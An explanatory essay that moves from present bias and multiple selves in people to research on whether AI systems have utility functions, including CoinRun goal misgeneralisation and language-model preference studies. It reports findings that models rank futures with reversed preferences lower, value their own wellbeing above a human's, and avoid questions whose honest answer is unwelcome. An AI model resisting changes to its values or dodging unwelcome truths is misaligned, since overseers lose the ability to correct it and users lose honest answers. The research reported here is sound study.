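| When Ruth decides | Enjoyment | Cost to health | Total | What she decides |
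| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The day before | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | −1.4 | Skip the biscuits |
| At teatime | 6 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | +0.4 | Eat them |

She has learned nothing new about biscuits or her health. The enjoyment has become immediate and the cost hasn't.

Ruth gives in only if β is below 0.75, so its size matters. Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang pooled 81 estimates from 62 papers in 2021. The average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other things, such as food and work. They found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish strong results, and correcting for this raised the overall figure to 0.87. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer pooled 220 estimates, all from one method and mostly for money, and got a β between 0.95 and 0.97.

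The results for food and work are more relevant to Ruth than those for money. Someone who takes $10 today over $11 next week may not be impatient for pleasure, since she can spend the $10 whenever she likes and may doubt that the experimenter will pay next week. People can borrow against money they expect to receive, but not against next week's snack. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week, then let them change their minds when it arrived. Many who had chosen a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one.

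Noise could produce part of this pattern too. Delay shrinks the difference between two options, just as dividing the probabilities does, so people should make more mistakes about distant choices than about immediate ones. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend the same stricter test here, which requires most choices to reverse as the moment approaches. Ruth's choices meet this test if she usually plans to skip the biscuits but usually eats them when the time comes.

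### One person or several?

A defender of utility maximisation can say that Ruth when she makes the plan and Ruth at teatime are like two people who disagree about biscuits, each maximising a different utility function. Robert Strotz proposed roughly this view in 1955, and economists now use it routinely.

In Laibson's model, all the selves share the same tastes and the same β, so one value of β has to fit every day's choices. Without that restriction, we could explain any change of mind by inventing a new self, and the idea would be empty. The model also predicts that if Ruth knows what she will do at teatime, she should guard against her later self by keeping biscuits out of the house, even at some expense, whereas someone with a single consistent utility function would never pay to lose an option.

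Some people will risk their own money to commit themselves to a plan. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11% signed up, and smokers who got the offer were about three percentage points more likely to have quit after a year than those who didn't. The low take-up doesn't fit the theory well. It might mean that most people don't foresee their own weakness, or that they want to keep their options open in case something unexpected happens. A model in which people can misjudge their future selves explains more behaviour, but it also rules out less.

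Dividing Ruth into two selves also concedes part of the original claim, because even if each self maximises a utility function, Ruth as a whole doesn't have one. Suppose that every morning she pays a neighbour a penny to take the biscuits away, and every afternoon she pays a penny to get them back. She loses two pennies a day, though neither self makes a mistake by its own standards. To say which payment was the error, we would have to decide whether the morning self's preferences or the afternoon self's count as Ruth's. Many economists side with the morning self because it isn't tempted. That is often reasonable, but the afternoon self tastes the biscuits and may know something about their value that the morning self has forgotten.

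## Whether AI systems act on utility functions

Some AI systems contain a utility function that people can read. A simple chess program, for example, may count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, and score a position by subtracting its opponent's total from its own. It looks a few moves ahead, assumes the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. Many modern programs learn how to score positions instead of using fixed points, but they still search for moves that lead to high scores.

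A chess program that scores positions by the value of the pieces maximises that score rather than its chance of winning. If it doesn't look far enough ahead, it may take a pawn, worth 1 point, and then lose its queen, worth 9. Its programmers can find out why it made the mistake, because the scoring and the search are separate parts of the code.

Most systems that learn by trial and error have no such readable part. What they have learned is spread across a huge number of adjustable settings, so researchers have to discover any goals they may have.

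### A learned goal that differed from the reward

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. In an experiment described in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end. It still dealt with the obstacles on the way, so it hadn't lost its skills.

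As with the robot that filled red jars, an agent would have earned the same reward in training whether it wanted the coin or wanted to reach the end. Moving the coin made it possible to tell the two goals apart. When the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the resulting agents missed it less often.

The experiment shows that a reward function doesn't determine what the trained system will pursue. It doesn't establish whether the agent wanted to reach the end of the level or had only learned to keep moving right, much as a rat can learn to take three steps forward. Testing the agent on levels that require a long detour to the left would help distinguish these explanations.

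This kind of test is harder to run on a language model. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, and then to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. This training could produce many different goals, or none. Researchers have therefore mostly started by asking models which outcomes they prefer.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

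In 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Their method has five steps:

1. Show a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It must answer with one letter. Ask 20 times, ten in each order.
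2. Fit a random utility model of Thurstone's kind to the answers.
3. Use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices between pairs that played no part in the fitting.
4. Pick sets of three outcomes at random and count how often the choices form a loop.
5. Ask about lotteries as well, and check whether each lottery's utility equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability.

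In the second step, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If $5,000 has an average utility of 1, a coffee mug has an average utility of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the money 84% of the time.

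Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000, concentrating on pairs that looked close and on outcomes they had rarely compared. Utilities fitted to the answers correctly predicted 92% of new choices by OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50% when the utilities were fitted to random answers.

For the lottery test, suppose that getting nothing has a utility of −1 and getting $100 has a utility of 1. A 50% chance of $100 should then have a utility of 0, so if the model's choices imply 0.4, the error is 0.4. The utility scale in this test comes from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, whereas the scale in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem comes from choices between lotteries. The two scales can differ even for an agent that satisfies every axiom of the theorem. A large error therefore doesn't prove that the model violates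 an axiom, though a small error is still a striking regularity.

### More capable models, more consistent answers

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, including small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. They compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which larger models tend to do better. A utility function predicted the choices of higher-scoring models better (a correlation of 0.76), and their errors on lotteries were smaller. For the largest models, loops appeared in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with the 25% expected if each pair were settled by a coin toss.

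More capable models also came closer to valuing intermediate steps for what they lead to. In one example, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If promotion has a utility of 1 and the alternative, burning out, has a utility of 0, then working hard should have a utility of 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The models' utilities fitted this pattern better when the probabilities were realistic than when they were absurd, for example when hard work made promotion less likely.

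The researchers also tried to predict an outcome's utility from the internal activity of three Llama models as they processed the outcome's description. This hardly worked for the smallest model, which has a billion parameters, but for the one with 70 billion it worked nearly as well as the utilities fitted to its choices. As with the recordings from monkeys' brains, this shows that information about the ranking is present, not that it causes the choices.

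The most disputed results concern the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny ranking nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs".

The exchange rates are less secure than the finding that the answers are consistent. To calculate them, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

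U(N) = a × ln N + b.

If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If b is 4.6 higher, the ratio is a hundred to one. Fairly small differences in utility therefore produce large ratios. The questions also don't specify what else is true of the world. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that treats cancer as already cured might put a low value on news of a cure, though they found little sign of such distortions.

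Another worrying result was that more capable models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. But the researchers say this doesn't show that present models resist attempts to change them. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%.

### The effect of option order

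Models often favour an answer because of its position or label. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the same outcome in either order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict choices better.

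Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effect directly by offering models two identical investments. They point out that a language model picks each token using exactly the logit formula. It computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a setting called temperature determines how closely its choices follow those numbers. A single choice between A and B therefore always fits a random utility model, so researchers need to test whether the numbers stay the same when the question changes.

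They gave twelve models choices between investments described by their average return and how much the return varied, and made the models answer at once, without reasoning. They corrected for position in every test except the one with identical options. Here are the scores for six of the models, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Treats identical options alike | Avoids loops | Ignores a plainly worse third option |
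| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The other six were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models.

A model that chooses A over an identical B 95% of the time scores 0.1 in the first column, and nine of the twelve models scored below that. Buchanan and Foster say this does no economic harm, because the investor gets the same investment either way. The last column matters more. A score of 0.12 there means that the odds of choosing one investment over another change roughly fifteenfold when a third, worse than both, is added. This can decide a close choice but rarely reverses a clear preference.

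All twelve models favoured an investment that had both a higher return and less risk than the alternative. They were all averse to risk, but to different degrees. For example, the utility function fitted to Qwen 3 8B gives a higher value to an investment with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% than to one with an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, while the function fitted to Ministral 3 8B ranks them the other way round. Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk, and its later choices closely matched the target. A model's consistent attitude to risk may therefore be the result of deliberate training by its developer.

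### When averaging creates a ranking

Averaging over both orders removes a simple pull towards "A", but it can also hide deeper inconsistencies. Suppose a model compares three outcomes, X, Y and Z, and its answers depend on the order in which it sees each pair:

| | One order | Reversed order | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses X over Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses Y over Z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
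| Chooses X over Z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first order, the model usually picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a loop. With the order reversed, its choices form the opposite loop. The averages still form a ranking, with X at the top and Z at the bottom.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real data. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two wrongs was morally worse, such as physically hurting someone or being disloyal. The wrongs came from seven moral categories and six levels of severity. They presented every pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all.

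In 60% of the sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking of the seven categories. The model made all of those choices with at least 90% probability in only 13% of the sets. Only 22% of the sets passed the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used on people, which is whether the choices fit a mixture of rankings. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear and similar moral ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any single set.

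Wasson and colleagues emphasise how unstable the rankings were, but producing a ranking 60% of the time is much better than chance. With 21 pairs of categories, a system that chose at random would produce one about once in 400 attempts. The order effects are more damaging, because reversing the order changed the ranking, or which choices were inconsistent with it, in 87% of comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since swapping two neighbouring categories is enough to count, but in one case Grok moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

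### What reasoning changes

Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first, and reasoning can make a large difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The models obeyed the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

When Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, reasoned, it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff, such as a 10% chance of $100 over $5 for certain. It showed little of the loss aversion or distorted weighting of probabilities that prospect theory describes in people. A model can easily satisfy the axioms by calculating average payoffs for every question, so the result may show only that Qwen3-4B is good at arithmetic.

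A prompt could easily change these choices. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act out fear, it almost never gambled. When they told it to act out anger, it gambled more, even when the average payoff was lower than the sure amount. The model may have been following instructions, since its reasoning could refer to the requested emotion. Injecting fear signals into its internal activity had milder and less reliable effects.

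Tests of GARP, the condition a set of purchases must meet to fit some utility function, give similar results. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two options in choices about risk, timing, sharing and food. Its average consistency score (CCEI) was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the experiment used few budgets and only two goods at a time, which makes GARP easier to satisfy. Another study found that giving a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made it considerably less consistent.

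Andrews suggests testing each role separately, because we wouldn't expect two different advisers to agree. That seems fair when a developer wants each role to be consistent. But if the roles need separate tests, the preferences may belong to the role and not to the model. He also proposes penalising inconsistent choices during training. A model trained this way might pass every test, but that would not show that its objective was good.

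### When a model can decline to choose

A forced choice also hides gaps in a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster gave most models near-perfect scores for completeness, but their test only measured whether a model replied with one of the offered letters, which it could do without preferring any of the options.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking a side. Asked to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. When asked what to do in a detailed dilemma, some models, including Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, mostly picked a side, while others stayed neutral almost every time.

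This choice of method greatly affects whether a model's stated values seem to match its decisions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the researchers forced a choice both times. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers about values but still forced a choice in the dilemmas, because this left out comparisons on which the model had no clear view. When they allowed neutral answers in both, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Few clear choices then remained to build a ranking from, so the low figure is weak evidence that the models act against their values. It is better evidence that many of their rankings have gaps. (An answer of "depends" may also just mean that the question left out something important.)

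### Offering models what they prefer

A model may have a complete and stable ranking of outcomes without working towards the ones it ranks higher. Suppose an agent is competing for a prize, and extra effort would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. That effort is worth 5 units of utility if the prize has a utility of 50, but only 1 if the prize has a utility of 10. An agent that acts on its utilities should therefore tend to try harder for the prize it prefers, provided that effort itself lowers its utility.

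Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model, much as Mazeika and colleagues did. The outcomes included saving the lives of people of various nationalities or religions, saving animals, and political policies. The rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices.

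Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The researchers told the model that the work was for a competition, and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if it won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two pieces of work without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

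The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties. The aggregates cover all seven models and four tasks.

| Comparison | First version preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

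Offering the models an outcome they preferred made no clear difference to the quality of their work. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but nothing close to the effect of asking for more effort. Because asking improved their work, the models weren't already doing their best. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than offering nothing.

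The models may not have believed the sponsor's offers were real. They did worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they weren't ignoring the offers completely, but training to avoid helping with harmful projects could cause that reaction whether or not they believed the offers. The experiment therefore shows that models can rank outcomes consistently without treating them as incentives in a task like this. It doesn't rule out that some outcome could motivate them. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

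### Making models do the tasks they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks instead of distant outcomes, then start on the ones they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then did it. In the others, models chose between questions to answer or between workplace assignments.

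Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. This held among tasks that needed about the same amount of writing, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective writing they produced when free to write about anything.

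The models tended to avoid questions where the honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the fitted preferences imply that a model would pick such a question over one with little risk of an unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, these questions separate two things that usually go together, in this case helpful answers and welcome ones. But the estimate relies on each model's own labels for the questions, and the models disagreed moderately on those labels. The models may also have been avoiding something else that tends to go with the label.

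More capable models also made choices with fewer loops. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of loops was −0.67. Position bias explains part of the trend. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for the workplace assignments, which is not statistically significant. They prefer the figures that include every model, because a loop is inconsistent whatever causes it. Those figures are reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but they are weaker evidence that more capable models have a more consistent ranking of tasks.

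These results don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, because someone might sincerely prefer peace to war in a distant country without ever acting on it, yet always do the crossword before the ironing. Wang and colleagues show that models have fairly stable preferences about what to do next and that they start the tasks they choose. But a model that has just written "Option B" only has to continue with B, without overcoming an obstacle or giving anything up. The researchers also cut off the workplace assignments after 300 tokens, so most of the work was never done.

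### What would show a stable goal

None of these experiments tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026, and none followed an agent through a long piece of work. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest leading models because of the cost. In their closest experiment to this kind of work, Wang and colleagues gave models free time with a computer and web access for at most ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more in each session, but ten turns are too few to show whether a model would keep pursuing something over days of work.

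Games with several rounds provide some evidence about whether preferences carry over from one situation to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games, such as sharing a limited resource, in which private gain conflicts with the common good. They estimated how much weight each model put on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, while allowing for mistakes and limited planning. Standard preference tests didn't consistently predict how the models played. But estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, as we would expect if something stable guided the choices. The researchers had instructed the models to adopt various priorities, though, so the instructions may explain part of this consistency.

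A stronger test would give an agent chances to pursue an outcome that nobody had told it to pursue. Suppose a model consistently ranks protecting a rainforest above funding a museum. Researchers could have it buy supplies for an office from two firms, one of which donates to the rainforest and the other to the museum. If protecting the rainforest is one of its goals, we can predict how it will respond to changes:

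| Change | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- |
| The firms swap the causes they support | Switch firms |
| Both firms stop donating | Buy from whichever is cheaper or better |
| The rainforest donor's website breaks | Look for another way to order, if it isn't too much trouble |
| The rainforest donor charges slightly more | Sometimes pay the extra |
| The researchers reword the task or reorder the options | Choose as before |

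An agent that preferred the first firm only for its name would fail the test when the firms swapped causes, and one that mentioned the rainforest only when asked would show no pattern. The researchers would also have to change the agent's role and instructions to rule out that it was doing what it thought its user wanted.

Researchers would have to make their predictions before seeing the results, because they can always find a utility function that fits what an agent has already done. The most convincing evidence would be a ranking, based on the agent's answers to simple questions, that predicted what it did in very different work, such as planning a trip or writing software, including the indirect steps it took and what it gave up. If researchers needed a new ranking for each kind of work, a utility function might still describe the agent's behaviour well in each, but they would have no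 good reason to say that it was pursuing a single goal throughout.
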